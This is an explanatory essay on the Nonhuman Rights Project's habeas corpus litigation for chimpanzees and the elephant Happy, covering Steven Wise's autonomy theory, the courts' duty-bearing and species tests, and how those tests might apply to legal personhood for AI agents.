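# The Nonhuman Rights Project and the debate over legal personhood for AI

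## The organisation and Steven Wise's legal theory

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) is a US nonprofit that asks state courts to recognise particular captive animals, so far chimpanzees and elephants, as legal persons with a right to liberty. The lawyer Steven Wise (1950–2024) founded it and developed its legal theory. According to New York's highest court, no court had granted any of its petitions as of 2022. But the lawsuits led judges to explain in writing what they think makes something a legal person, and people who argue about the legal status of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite those opinions.

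### Legal persons and habeas corpus

A legal person is any entity that can hold rights, duties or both in law, and it need not be human. Humans are natural persons, whom the law recognises because they are human. A company is a juristic person, which lawmakers create for a purpose. Anything else is a thing, which has no rights and which people can own, sell or lock up.

Wise's 2019 article *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins* gives examples of how poorly "person" and "human" match. New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a person in 2017. India's Supreme Court recognised the Sikh scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as a person in 2000 so that it could own property. Slaves in New York were human beings but not legal persons until the last of them were freed in 1827. When a Native American first sought habeas corpus, in 1879, the US government argued that he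 was not a person. Wise relies most on *Byrn*, a 1972 case about fetuses, in which New York's Court of Appeals called legal personality "a policy determination" and not a matter of biology. On that view, a judge can recognise a chimpanzee as a person without finding that it is human.

Personhood does not come with a fixed set of rights. New York has let people name a pet as the beneficiary of a trust since 1996. Only persons can be trust beneficiaries, so Wise argues that the state's pets are already persons for that one purpose. They have no right to a court-appointed guardian, which he does not see as a contradiction.

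Habeas corpus (Latin for "you have the body") is a court order requiring whoever confines someone to justify the confinement or end it. It dates from at least the early thirteenth century. Somebody else can petition for the prisoner, as a parent might for a child. If the custodian can't show legal authority for the detention, the prisoner may go free. Habeas corpus appealed to Wise because it is available only to persons, so petitioning for an animal was a way to ask a judge to decide whether the animal is a person.

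### A campaign built on judge-made law

Wise began as a personal injury lawyer and turned to animal cases after reading the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. In 1985 he and the law professor David Favre, both officers of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, began planning a long campaign to end the status of animals as things. Wise guessed it would take about thirty years before he could file a suit with some chance of winning.

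Sources disagree about when the NhRP began. According to *Steven Wise Tribute, Part III* (2024), by his colleagues Stein, Price-Wise and Choplin, Wise founded the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights in 1995. The NhRP started as a project of that centre in 2007, and the centre took the project's name in 2012. The NhRP itself gives 1995 as its launch year. Wise largely settled the question in The Gazelle's profile *Steven Wise*, where he said that for the first twelve years "it was essentially me".

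The NhRP filed its first suits in December 2013, on behalf of four chimpanzees in New York. The suits relied on the common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than on statutes passed by a legislature. Each US state has its own common law and its own high court, so a defeat in one state does not bind judges in another, and the NhRP picks the states it thinks most promising. It files for one or a few named animals, attaches affidavits from scientists (Jane Goodall was among them), asks for a transfer to a sanctuary, and appeals or files again when it loses. Its immediate goal is for one state high court to declare that one animal has the capacity for one right. In interview clips from Gooseberry Productions, Wise said he was looking for the judges who become famous by changing a rule that has "gone out of fashion".

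The Nonhuman Rights Project campaigns publicly as well as bringing lawsuits. In 2026 it was collecting signatures for the release of elephants from zoos in Pittsburgh, Fresno and the Bronx. It also ran education work and a separate programme to find new routes to legal rights.

### From autonomy to a right to liberty

Wise published the theory in *Rattling the Cage* (2000), a book about chimpanzees and bonobos, and extended it to other species in *Drawing the Line* (2002). He summarised it in a 2008 article, *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals*. The following account combines his reasoning with that in the NhRP's petitions.

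1. Judges guard bodily liberty with special care, and habeas corpus is the tool they use.
2. They guard it because people are autonomous. In practice they ask for little: a woman counts as autonomous if she has preferences and can act on them, even if she cannot weigh her choices well.
3. Some animals are autonomous in this same modest sense.
4. Equality means treating like cases alike, so a judge who protects one autonomous being cannot refuse another merely because of its species.
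5. The animal therefore has a right to liberty, and anything with a right is a legal person.

Step 3 needs a threshold, and Wise's was "practical autonomy". A being has it if she can desire something, can intentionally act to get it, and has enough sense of self to understand, "even dimly", that she is the one who wants it and is trying to get it. Wise argued that chimpanzees easily meet this threshold because they deceive, pretend, solve problems that require them to picture something absent, and know something of what others see.

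Wise held that practical autonomy implies sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He wrote in 2008 that consciousness and sentience "are implicit" in the definition of practical autonomy. He did not argue for this there, and seems to have thought it obvious that an animal that wants things can also feel. But sentience does not imply practical autonomy, because an animal might feel pain and still lack the sense of self that Wise requires. The liberty argument would not apply to such an animal.

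Wise built his legal theory on autonomy for tactical reasons, although the more familiar case for animals starts from suffering. Salon's review of *Drawing the Line* (2002) reports that he agreed in principle with critics who would ground rights in the capacity to suffer, but thought that this capacity "appears irrelevant to common-law judges" when they decide who gets basic rights. The legal scholar Jessica Eisen doubts that he had to rely on autonomy. Eisen (2022), in *Litigating Animal Captivity*, points out that Wise chose cognitive ability as the test for habeas corpus, since no statute or settled line of cases requires it. Eisen would instead ask whether the animal has a substantial interest in its own liberty, which would make a hearing focus on how captivity affects the animal rather than on its abilities in a laboratory.

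Step 2 is the weakest step in the argument. It moves from "judges value autonomy" to "autonomy is why humans have the right", and someone can accept the first claim and deny the second. Wise partly avoided this problem by treating equality as a separate ground that needs only a comparison. Infants and severely impaired adults have a right to bodily integrity though they lack autonomy, while a chimpanzee with a far more complex mind has no rights. He also allowed for proportional rights, so that an animal that came close to practical autonomy might receive a reduced form of liberty, much as a court may let a severely impaired adult move freely within an institution but not outside it.

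### The autonomy scale

Because nobody can observe a sense of self directly, *Drawing the Line* scores species from 0.0 to 1.0. Wise took the idea from the zoologist Donald Griffin. Famous Trials' *Comparing Species* explains that the number measures how certain we are that a species has any autonomy. Humans get 1.0 and chimpanzees .98, and any species that recognises itself in a mirror should get at least .90.

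There is some good evidence in the dog's favour. A dog playing fetch with someone who has turned away will bring the ball round and drop it in front of the person, as if it knew that the person had to see the ball before throwing it. But formal studies of dog intelligence were rare when Wise wrote, and he gave dogs a score of .68. According to Salon, an animal needed to score above .70 to be a legal person with at least some rights, so dogs narrowly missed. If the score is a degree of certainty, the shortage of studies is a sensible reason to mark dogs down, and a few good experiments could lift them over the line without any change in dogs. Salon's reviewer comes close to reading the score differently, as meaning that dogs are about two-thirds as autonomous as humans.

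*Don't slander your parrot*, another review of the book, in the Christian Science Monitor, puts the cut-off for rights to bodily liberty and bodily integrity at 0.9. The two figures probably belong to different levels of proof. In the 2008 article, Wise borrows the precautionary principle from environmental law and favours caution where there is evidence of practical autonomy and the possible harm is grave. He also says that great apes and some whales and dolphins have practical autonomy, while African elephants and grey parrots "probably do". That fits a cut-off of 0.9 for near-certainty and a lower one for precaution. It also means that elephants, later the NhRP's clients in several states, were the lowest-ranked of the animals that qualified in 2002.

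The Monitor's reviewer complained that the figures look more precise than they are, and asked why a honeybee deserves .59 rather than .58 or .6. The complaint is fair, because a gap of about .02 separates the dog from legal personhood, and it is hard to believe anyone can measure confidence in an animal's sense of self that finely.

### *Somerset v. Stewart*

Wise's model for what a judge could do was an English case of 1772, the subject of his book *Though the Heavens May Fall* (2005). James Somerset, an enslaved man, had escaped in England from a man who claimed to own him under Virginia law. He was being held aboard a ship bound for the West Indies when his supporters went to court. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the King's Bench, issued a writ of habeas corpus. He held that slavery was "so odious" that only positive law (in effect, legislation) could support it, found no such law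 in England, and freed Somerset.

The case appeals to the NhRP because a common-law judge, with no precedent to follow, allowed a man whom another claimed as property to use the writ of habeas corpus. In the NhRP's view, this was the first time a court treated a slave as a person who could seek the writ, and the organisation asks judges to take the same step for an animal.

Eisen thinks Wise badly overstates what the case and the writ achieved. His subtitle credits the trial with leading to "the end of human slavery", but American slavery formally ended almost a century later, under a different legal system, after a civil war and the resistance of enslaved people. Even in England, no rush of writs followed. The writ did not threaten slavery where colonial legislatures had authorised it, because habeas corpus tests whether a detention is lawful, not whether the law is just. Eisen finds the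 same pattern at Guantánamo Bay. Detainees won access to the writ in the US Supreme Court, but by her account the federal appeals court in Washington then sided with the government in every case where the government contested a detainee's claim. She also objects to Wise's triumphal tone, because it treats the struggle of Black Americans as finished and the struggle for animals as its successor.

Some of these criticisms apply more to Wise's history than to his legal argument, which depends only on the fact that one judge freed one man. The point about positive law is more serious. Any English statute authorising slavery would have overridden Mansfield's ruling, and American statutes and regulations authorise most forms of animal captivity. A court could recognise an elephant as a person and still rule against her because her confinement was lawful. Eisen suggests that the NhRP would have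 a more plausible claim if it argued that particular zoos or owners break animal welfare law, but the organisation has rejected this approach in favour of a common-law right to liberty.

### Posner's review and the computer objection

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, reviewed *Rattling the Cage* for the Yale Law Journal (*Animal Rights*, 2000). He conceded that chimpanzees are more likely than not to have consciousness, perhaps at the level of very small children, and that Wise's step-by-step strategy was the one the Supreme Court had used to dismantle segregation. Singer called the review's tone respectful when he opened a debate with Posner in Slate (*Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner*, 2001).

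Posner rejected cognition as the basis for rights. Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*, which prints critics' arguments next to responses from Wise, quotes the main passages. Posner wrote that most people would find it offensive to give a monkey greater rights than a profoundly disabled human because the monkey scored higher on cognition. He argued that ranking animals by intelligence invites the joke "They don't have syntax, so we can eat them." He complained that Wise gives judges no idea where his approach leads after chimpanzees. He also warned that treating chimpanzees and human infants as equals may lead to worse treatment of humans rather than better treatment of chimpanzees.

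The review uses computers as a counterexample. Posner imagined a machine with as many "neurons" as a chimpanzee, wired in a similar way, and thought that it "may well be conscious". Wise wants the law to treat individuals with similar cognitive capacities alike whatever their species, so he would apparently have to treat the machine like the chimpanzee, which Posner considered a problem for the theory. Animal People's review *Animal Rights* notes that Posner raised the question again in a later essay collection, this time with both Wise and Singer.

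Wise's responses on the Famous Trials page never mention computers. The closest he comes is a general statement that personhood "is not connected to biology" and that autonomy should qualify its holders for liberty "whoever they might be". Taken literally, this accepts Posner's conclusion without treating it as a problem for the theory. A conscious computer that had desires, acted on them and knew them as its own would meet the test for practical autonomy, but one that matched a chimpanzee's performance and felt nothing would fail, because Wise included consciousness and sentience in the definition. Both results are inferences from his premises that he does not draw in those responses.

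Wise had a better answer to the objection about disabled humans. He wrote that the NhRP has never argued that autonomy is required for personhood, only that it is enough. If so, a human without autonomy loses nothing when a chimpanzee gains a right. His other reply to the worry about levelling down was that it has never happened, and he gave the example that no man lost his vote because women gained theirs. This reply is less convincing because Posner was concerned about what might follow once judges start measuring minds, which giving women the vote did not require.

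### The film and the succession

The documentary *Unlocking the Cage* (2016) follows Wise through part of the chimpanzee litigation. He died of brain cancer on 15 February 2024, aged 73. An obituary in Nautilus remembered him as someone who wanted to have conversations and not to scold. By October 2026 Jessica Almy was the NhRP's executive director. That month the organisation published Holt's *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant* (2026), which included Almy's tribute to Kimba, whom the NhRP had tried to free from a Colorado zoo. Almy promised to keep fighting for a right to liberty for elephants and other animals.

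## The chimpanzee cases and the test of bearing duties

In December 2013, the NhRP filed its first suits, three nearly identical petitions on behalf of four chimpanzees in New York. Tommy lived in a shed on a trailer sales lot in Gloversville, and Kiko in a cement building in Niagara Falls. Hercules and Leo lived at Stony Brook University, where researchers used them to study how primates move. The NhRP argued that the chimpanzees had a common-law right to liberty and asked for them to be moved to a sanctuary. It did not accuse anyone of breaking an animal welfare law.

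In New York, a case like this starts in the Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. Appeals go to one of the four regional departments of the Appellate Division and then, usually with permission, to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. All three trial judges turned the NhRP down.

### The rulings, 2014 to 2018

The Third Department unanimously rejected Tommy's appeal in December 2014, in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. No court had ever freed an animal through habeas corpus, but Peters (2014), writing for the court, accepted that this did not settle the matter, because the writ has always been flexible. Tommy lost because the court held that chimpanzees cannot carry legal duties, take on responsibilities to society or answer in law for what they do. Under the court's duty-bearing test, a being that can't do these things should not have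 the legal rights that humans have, including liberty. Peters added that the NhRP was free to ask the legislature for stronger protections.

Kiko lost a month later for a different reason. In *Matter of the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015), the Fourth Department of the New York Appellate Division assumed for the sake of argument that Kiko was a person but still dismissed his case. The judges reasoned that habeas corpus is for ending a confinement, and the NhRP only wanted to move Kiko to a better one.

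This ground is weaker than it looks, because the Court of Appeals had once let a prisoner use the writ to challenge his transfer from prison to an institution for insane prisoners. It had refused the writ to a man who only wanted to leave a special unit inside his prison. Judge Eugene Fahey of the Court of Appeals later wrote that moving a chimpanzee to a sanctuary is like moving between institutions, and that the Appellate Division had misread the precedent. The department that ruled on Tommy and Kiko in 2017 thought the precedent did not help the NhRP, which it said was not challenging the legality of the detention. But the NhRP had conceded only that the detention broke no statute, and its whole case was that the detention violated the common law.

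Hercules and Leo's first case ended on procedural grounds, so the NhRP filed again in Manhattan. Jaffe (2015), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, ordered the university to come to court and justify holding them, which gave both sides a proper hearing for the first time. She agreed that the NhRP could sue on the chimpanzees' behalf and rejected the fear of a flood of lawsuits as a reason to refuse. But a New York trial judge must follow another department's ruling when her own department has none on the point, so she had to apply *Lavery* and dismiss the case. She did not have to follow *Presti*, because her own department had allowed transfers. She closed sympathetically, writing that efforts to extend rights to chimpanzees may succeed some day, but she refused to treat the past mistreatment of slaves and women as a legal basis for animal personhood. The chimpanzees reached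 a sanctuary in Georgia in March 2018 without a court order.

By then the NhRP had filed second petitions for Tommy and Kiko, with about sixty pages of new evidence from Jane Goodall and five other experts that chimpanzees do bear duties, among themselves and in groups with humans. The First Department of New York's Appellate Division rejected the petitions in June 2017 in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, ruling first that they were repeat petitions with nothing new in them. The judges then endorsed the duty-bearing test, adding that no one had suggested a chimpanzee could be fit to stand trial. They also agreed with *Presti* about transfers and said that the legislature was better suited to decide on animal rights.

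The NhRP published its objections as notes on a copy of Webber's opinion, *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. It claimed that none of its 2013 affidavits had dealt with duties, since it could not have foreseen the test. But *Letter-Brief of Amicus Curiae Richard L. Cupp Jr* quotes the NhRP's 2013 brief, which cited an expert for the claim that chimpanzees have "some level of moral agency". The NhRP had a better objection in the wording of the statute. A judge may refuse a repeat petition if an earlier court has determined that the detention was legal, and no court had determined that for Tommy or Kiko.

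In May 2018 the Court of Appeals declined to hear the case. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Fahey (2018) agreed with that result and said he would probably have voted against the NhRP because the petitions repeated earlier ones. But he stressed that the refusal was not a ruling on the merits, and he doubted that the court had been right to deny the chimpanzees a hearing in 2015, when he had voted with the majority.

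### The social contract and a dictionary error

Peters supported the duty-bearing test with some definitions and with social contract theory, under which society gives its members rights and they agree, openly or by implication, to take on responsibilities in return. She cited two articles by Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University, for this theory.

Seventeen philosophers, including Andrews and Comstock, attacked the theory in an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. They submitted the *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* to the Court of Appeals in February 2018. Thirteen of them, again including Andrews and Comstock, later expanded it into a book. *Chimpanzee Rights* argues that the court had the social contract backwards. Only persons can make a contract, so the contract cannot be what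 makes them persons. In Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, people have natural rights before the contract and give up some of those rights when they join it. The contract turns persons into citizens, and the NhRP never sought citizenship for Tommy.

The philosophers also think that a modern version of the theory could include animals. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their position in it. Mark Rowlands adds that they should not know their species either, in which case they would want rules that protect animals. Martha Nussbaum doubts that the theory can be extended this far, but she concludes that we should give up the theory and keep the idea of justice for animals.

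Historical evidence also counts against the court. Wise points out that habeas corpus has long protected people outside the social contract. Besides the Guantánamo detainees, he cites a slave whom a Connecticut court freed in 1837, even though it accepted that slaves were not part of the "social compact".

Cupp replies that judges do not adopt philosophical theories whole, just as America's founders used Locke to explain what a democracy rests on without accepting every detail of his theory. This fairly describes how courts work, but it weakens the argument against Tommy. If the social contract only loosely explains why rights and duties usually go together, it can't show that they must go together in every case.

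Wise also had a more technical objection, based on the work of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Hohfeld divided what lawyers call "rights" into several types, including claims, which mean that somebody else has a duty to you, and immunities, which mean that somebody else lacks the power to change your legal position. Wise argued that bodily liberty is an immunity, so the ability to bear duties is irrelevant to it. He could have gone further, because even a claim does not require its holder to have duties. A baby has a claim to be fed, and the duty to feed it falls on its parents. Cupp answers that Hohfeld was describing relations between persons and so can't tell us who is a person. Cupp is right, but the baby example still shows that having a right does not logically require having a duty.

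Peters quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted John Salmond's treatise *Jurisprudence* as saying that a person is any being the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". In 2017 the NhRP's lawyers looked up the treatise and found that Salmond had written "rights or duties". According to Lo's *What Is A Legal Person?*, Salmond's next sentence adds that such a being is a person "whether a human being or not". The Nonhuman Rights Project (2017) states in a motion that it wrote to the dictionary's editor, Bryan Garner, on 6 April and that he replied the same day that he had marked the passage for correction. The First Department refused to consider the exchange. Soderberg confirms in a law journal article that the corrected wording appeared in the dictionary's eleventh edition in 2019.

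Lo overstates the importance of the misquotation in calling it "a fundamental error at the heart of the court's decision". Peters also relied on the social contract, the dictionary's own definition of a person, several court decisions and another treatise, by John Chipman Gray, and correcting the quotation affects none of these. Gray's book, though, gives the court weak support. Peters cited page 27 for the view that a person is a subject of "rights and duties", but Wise quotes the same page as saying that someone with rights but no duties is a person too. Scholars today also tend to use the looser definition. *Legal Personhood*, an introduction from Cambridge, reports that people most often understand legal persons as beings that hold "rights and/or duties".

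### Infants and the human community

The obvious objection to the duty-bearing test is that infants and comatose adults have rights even though they can't bear duties. Peters answered in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". In 2017 the First Department said only that infants and comatose people are still "members of the human community".

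Fahey argued that if infants keep their rights because they are human, then Tommy lost because he is not human, not because he could not bear duties. Fahey drew on the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between a moral agent, who can choose to act as morality requires, and a moral patient, who can be wronged. Infants are patients but not agents, and Fahey saw no reason why a chimpanzee could not be the same. He would have set aside the definition of "person" and asked directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, given what the species is like. He left that question open, but wrote of the chimpanzee that there is "no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

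*Human Responsibility, Not Legal Personhood, For Nonhuman Animals* (Cupp, 2015) offers the best defence of the collective reply. It argues that personhood never depended on testing each individual. Humans are the only beings we know of that normally have enough moral agency to live under a system of rights and duties. An infant or a severely impaired adult belongs to the human community as somebody's child, parent or sibling, and the rest of us know that we could become impaired ourselves.

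Cupp also shares Posner's worry that tying personhood to intelligence could lower the status of impaired humans, though he expects any such change to be gradual and accepts that the NhRP does not want it. He would rather make humans more responsible for how they treat animals, and thinks this is already working. Only six states had felony penalties for serious animal cruelty in 1990, and by 2014 all of them did.

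Andrews and colleagues call Cupp's position circular, and summarise it as "humans are persons because humans are humans". This is unfair to the version above, which does give a reason for singling out humans. The main problem with that reason is that it decides an individual's rights by what is normal for a group. If moral agency matters because it lets someone take part in a system of law, it is not clear why a being who will never have it should benefit because others like it do. Cupp's point about family ties helps explain why we care about impaired humans, but it makes their rights depend on other people's attachments. It would also seem to give some protection to a much-loved dog.

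### Applying the test to AI

None of these judges considered AI, so applying their test to it requires inference. In a 2017 article comparing the legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees, S. M. Solaiman concluded that robots do not meet the requirements for personhood. Solaiman mainly had industrial robots in mind. AI agents, which can write software or make purchases with little supervision, are a harder case. Whether they pass depends on whether the test requires the individual to be able to bear duties, requires this only of its kind, or allows it to rely on humans to act for it.

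| | Can this individual bear duties? | Is bearing duties normal for its kind? | Could it meet duties through humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes, through a parent or guardian |
| Company | Only with people acting for it | Only with people acting for them | Yes, through directors and staff |
| Chimpanzee | No, according to the *Lavery* courts | No | Possibly, through a trustee |
| AI agent | Disputed | Depends what its kind is | Yes, if the law provided for it |

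The *Lavery* courts counted infants as persons because they belong to a kind that can bear duties, and companies because of the humans behind them. They did not test whether each individual could bear duties, since infants would have failed. Under these explanations, a person is either a human being or something that humans use to act for them, and the ability to bear duties has very little effect on who counts as a person.

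If acting through humans is enough to bear duties, it is also hard to exclude chimpanzees. The NhRP already sets up a trust for each animal it represents in New York and Connecticut, and a trustee could use such a fund to pay for any damage Tommy did. A court that wanted to exclude him would also have to require that the entity serve human interests, as Cupp says companies do. An AI agent working for a company would meet that condition too, but the company can already bear the duties, so there would be little reason to create a second legal person.

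An AI agent's kind is much less clear than a chimpanzee's, because judges have no equivalent of biology for classifying software. If its kind is all AI systems, that includes spam filters and chess programs, and bearing duties is not the norm. If its kind is the set of copies of a single model, the copies are so alike that if one could bear duties, nearly all could. Cupp limits his argument to "beings of which we are presently aware", so it does not rule out a future AI. An AI with enough moral agency would undermine his claim that only humans meet the norm. But he also describes the legal system as "intrinsically human", so he might well find another reason to refuse it personhood.

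An AI agent that reliably follows the law might still not bear duties in the sense the courts had in mind. It would do well on the First Department's example, fitness for trial, because current language models can explain a criminal charge and help draft a defence. But the NhRP's experts also described chimpanzees that follow rules, make fair offers and shun those who break social norms, and this did not help Tommy. Cupp replied that even ants probably have something like a sense of responsibility to their colony. He thinks what matters is whether we could justly hold the individual accountable for breaking a rule.

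Holding someone accountable usually means making them pay compensation or punishing them. An AI agent has no money to pay with because the law treats it as a thing, and things cannot own property. Its lack of money is therefore a bad reason to deny it personhood, and adults with no money still owe duties. Andrews and colleagues make a similar point about chimpanzees, who have no legal duties because courts have refused to treat them as persons. A legislature could give an AI agent a fund or require insurance for it, so that its victims would be paid.

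Deterrence is a more serious problem, because changing the system's legal status would not solve it. A fine deters a company because the people who run it don't want to lose money, but an AI agent may not care about losing anything. Its developer could retrain it or shut it down after an offence, but that is closer to how the authorities treat a dangerous chimpanzee. As Cupp notes, they confine or kill the animal to protect others, not because it is to blame. Some humans are not deterred by punishment either and still have duties, but a court can point out that they belong to a kind whose members normally are deterred.

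Whether an AI agent can bear a duty depends on what "bearing a duty" means. Some AI agents may already qualify if it only means being able to understand a legal instruction and comply with it. But if it means answering for a breach in a way that matters to the one who answers, an AI agent would need interests of its own, and nobody has established that any AI has them. Under the first definition, a system that feels nothing could pass a test that a suffering chimpanzee fails, which is the opposite of what Wise's practical autonomy would imply. Passing would not by itself give the system a right to liberty, because the *Lavery* courts treated the ability to bear duties as necessary for having rights but never said it was enough.

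A legislature can also make the test irrelevant. Both *Lavery* courts told the NhRP to take its case to lawmakers. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes how Idaho Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then became the first state to pass a law denying personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and the law makes no exception for an AI that can bear duties.

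## Happy and the other elephant cases

New York's Court of Appeals refused to hear the chimpanzee cases, but in 2021 it agreed to hear one about an elephant named Happy. On 14 June 2022 it ruled against her 5–2. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* that habeas corpus protects only human beings, regardless of an elephant's abilities. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent.

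### Happy's life and the evidence

Happy is an Asian elephant who was captured in the wild when she was about a year old. She came to the Bronx Zoo in 1977 with a companion, Grumpy, and gave rides to visitors. In 2002 the zoo put Grumpy down after other elephants attacked and injured her. Happy's next companion, Sammie, developed liver disease, and the zoo put her down in 2006. By the time of the ruling, Happy had lived without a companion for sixteen years, in an enclosure of about an acre. The zoo's one other elephant, Patty, lived next door, but the two did not get on.

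Nobody in the case disputed that elephants are intelligent. The NhRP filed affidavits from several researchers, including Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants in the field for over forty years. They described long memories, deliberate communication and apparent mourning, in which elephants guard their dead and cover the bodies with earth. Poole reported that one elephant winced when another stretched her trunk towards a live wire. Happy was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror, an ability that should earn a species at least .90 on Wise's scale.

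The trial judge, Alison Tuitt, found that Happy was autonomous and "more than just a legal thing, or property". But she had to follow the appellate rulings on chimpanzees, so she dismissed the petition with regret.

The two sides disagreed about whether Happy would benefit from a move. The NhRP wanted her sent to a sanctuary, and a 2,300-acre one in California had offered to take her for free. The zoo's chief veterinarian replied that she was healthy and that moving her would put her long-term health at risk. A colleague added that even short moves within the zoo had gone badly. The NhRP's experts had written about elephants in general, not about Happy's condition, and the NhRP did not claim that the zoo was breaking any animal welfare law. No judge weighed this evidence, because the case ended on a motion to dismiss.

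### The majority's reasons

DiFiore began with the species rule, writing that autonomy and intelligence do not qualify anyone for habeas corpus because it protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". This rule avoids the problem infants pose for the duty-bearing test, since a baby qualifies by being human. Fahey thought the chimpanzee courts had really been applying something close to it. But the rule gives no reason why being human should matter. Rivera called it "question begging in its purest form", because the court had to decide whether the law should recognise an animal's liberty.

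The precedents DiFiore cited for the rule do little to support it. Wilson points out that one of them concerned a ranch that objected to the army conscripting its worker. Another, *Pierson v. Post* (1805), was about who owns a hunted animal, and the judges twice mentioned the "natural liberty" of wild animals. Wilson thinks this contradicts DiFiore's majority opinion, but he makes too much of the phrase, which seems to mean only that nobody had caught the animal yet.

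DiFiore next argued that the NhRP had defeated its own case by asking for a transfer. New York judges normally grant the writ only to someone entitled to immediate release, and Happy could at most be moved from one lawful confinement to another. This repeats the argument in *Presti* and has the same problems. Wilson adds that judges long used habeas corpus to move children from one household to another, and nobody thought they had to release a child from custody altogether. Rivera answered that Happy couldn't simply be released into the Bronx because humans had taken her from her herd and kept her captive for life.

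The majority's third argument was a softer version of the duty-bearing test. DiFiore wrote that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to take on duties, which animals can do "neither individually nor collectively". The word "collectively" allows infants to count as persons because humans as a group can bear duties, and Peters had used it the same way in 2014. The majority did not need this argument, since its species rule would have excluded even an animal that could bear duties.

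The NhRP often points out that companies are legal persons without being human. DiFiore replied that companies are devices through which humans act, and that they take on duties in exchange for their rights. Companies also can't be held in custody, so federal courts have refused them habeas corpus. Rivera thought it still mattered that the law had recognized a person with no body. Both points can be right, because companies show that a legal person need not be human but not that any nonhuman person has a right to liberty. Wise himself insisted that different persons hold different rights.

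DiFiore warned that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" and lead to petitions against farmers, medical researchers, pet owners and police forces. Wilson called the wilder predictions "facially preposterous" because the NhRP wanted a hearing for only one elephant, and an ant could not make the showing Happy had made. He also noted that only two enslaved people gained their freedom during habeas proceedings in the year after *Somerset*, both through settlements.

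DiFiore's better question for the majority was what would keep farm animals out of court, since cows, pigs and chickens often live in much tighter confinement than Happy. Both dissenters answered that generations of selective breeding have suited domestic animals to life among people. That may explain why a dog is content in a house, but it does not show that a closely caged pig is content, and neither dissenter explains why such a pig should not get a hearing too.

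DiFiore ended by telling the NhRP to take its case to the legislature. She wrote that extending personhood "beyond living humans" was not a matter for the courts, and cited *Byrn*, the case about fetuses on which Wise relied most. Wise had read its phrase "a policy determination" as permission for judges to act, whereas the majority thought lawmakers should make the policy. DiFiore pointed to laws New York's legislature had already passed for animals, including a ban on most elephant acts and a rule that lets divorce courts consider a pet's best interests. In her view, these laws mean that animals are not mere "things", though they are not persons with a right to liberty either.

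This last reason is in tension with the majority's view that courts, not lawmakers, define the scope of habeas corpus, and that lawmakers cannot cut it back. The majority was therefore free to extend the writ and chose not to. Rivera was blunter that this was the courts' job, writing that "the common law is our bailiwick".

### Wilson's dissent

Wilson opened with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. He argued that Benga and Happy both suffered in a confinement that broke no statute and did society little or no good. He did not equate the two, and said that humans should have greater rights than elephants.

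Judge Wilson thought the argument over personhood was a distraction. New York's habeas statute uses the word "person", but all seven judges agreed that the statute governs only procedure and does not settle who can use the writ. "Happy is an elephant", Wilson wrote, and he argued that the court should have asked directly whether the law ought to let an elephant challenge her captivity.

Wilson argued against the duty-bearing test using Hohfeld's point that a right puts a duty on somebody else, so a right for Happy would put a duty on the zoo. He concluded that animals already have many rights. For example, federal law forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles, so eagles have a right not to be captured or killed.

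That conclusion is too quick, because a law against defacing monuments puts a duty on everybody, yet nobody thinks the monument has rights. Wilson partly deals with this in a footnote about two theories of rights. The interest theory requires the law to impose the duty at least partly for the holder's sake. A dog protected by an anti-cruelty law would then have rights and a monument would not, though wildlife laws are harder to classify when they aim to save a species rather than the individual animal. The will theory requires the holder to have some control over the person who owes the duty, but a representative could exercise that control for Happy.

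Wilson wanted a judge to weigh the value of Happy's confinement to her (good veterinary care, for instance), to the zoo and to the public against the value to her of leaving. He suspected that the zoo had little to lose, because it had decided in 2006 to take no more elephants. He would have sent the case back for a hearing that Happy might lose, and he said that a win for her would not mean a win for elephants in San Diego's 1,800-acre safari park.

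### Rivera's dissent and the majority's reply

Rivera agreed with much of this, but based the right to liberty on autonomy, as Wise had. She argued that the loss of liberty in itself harms an autonomous animal, however good its care. She would have granted the writ on the existing evidence and sent Happy to the sanctuary. She also argued that the legislature could add to an animal's protections but could not take away rights that come from its autonomy, which goes further than anything in Wilson's opinion.

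The majority replied that neither dissenter had given judges a standard they could apply. DiFiore wrote that courts use habeas corpus to decide whether a confinement is legal, but Wilson would have them decide where an animal would be "better off". She also wrote that Rivera had not defined autonomy, a term that might apply to "a vast number of species".

The complaint about Wilson is overstated. In every custody dispute, judges decide where a child would be better off, and Wilson says they once did so in habeas cases too. A stronger objection, which DiFiore also made, is that his test lets the captor's interests count against the captive's freedom. Nobody would keep an innocent man locked up because visitors enjoyed looking at him. Wilson was offering Happy something weaker than the human right to liberty, closer to a judge's review of whether the benefits of her captivity justify what it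 does to her.

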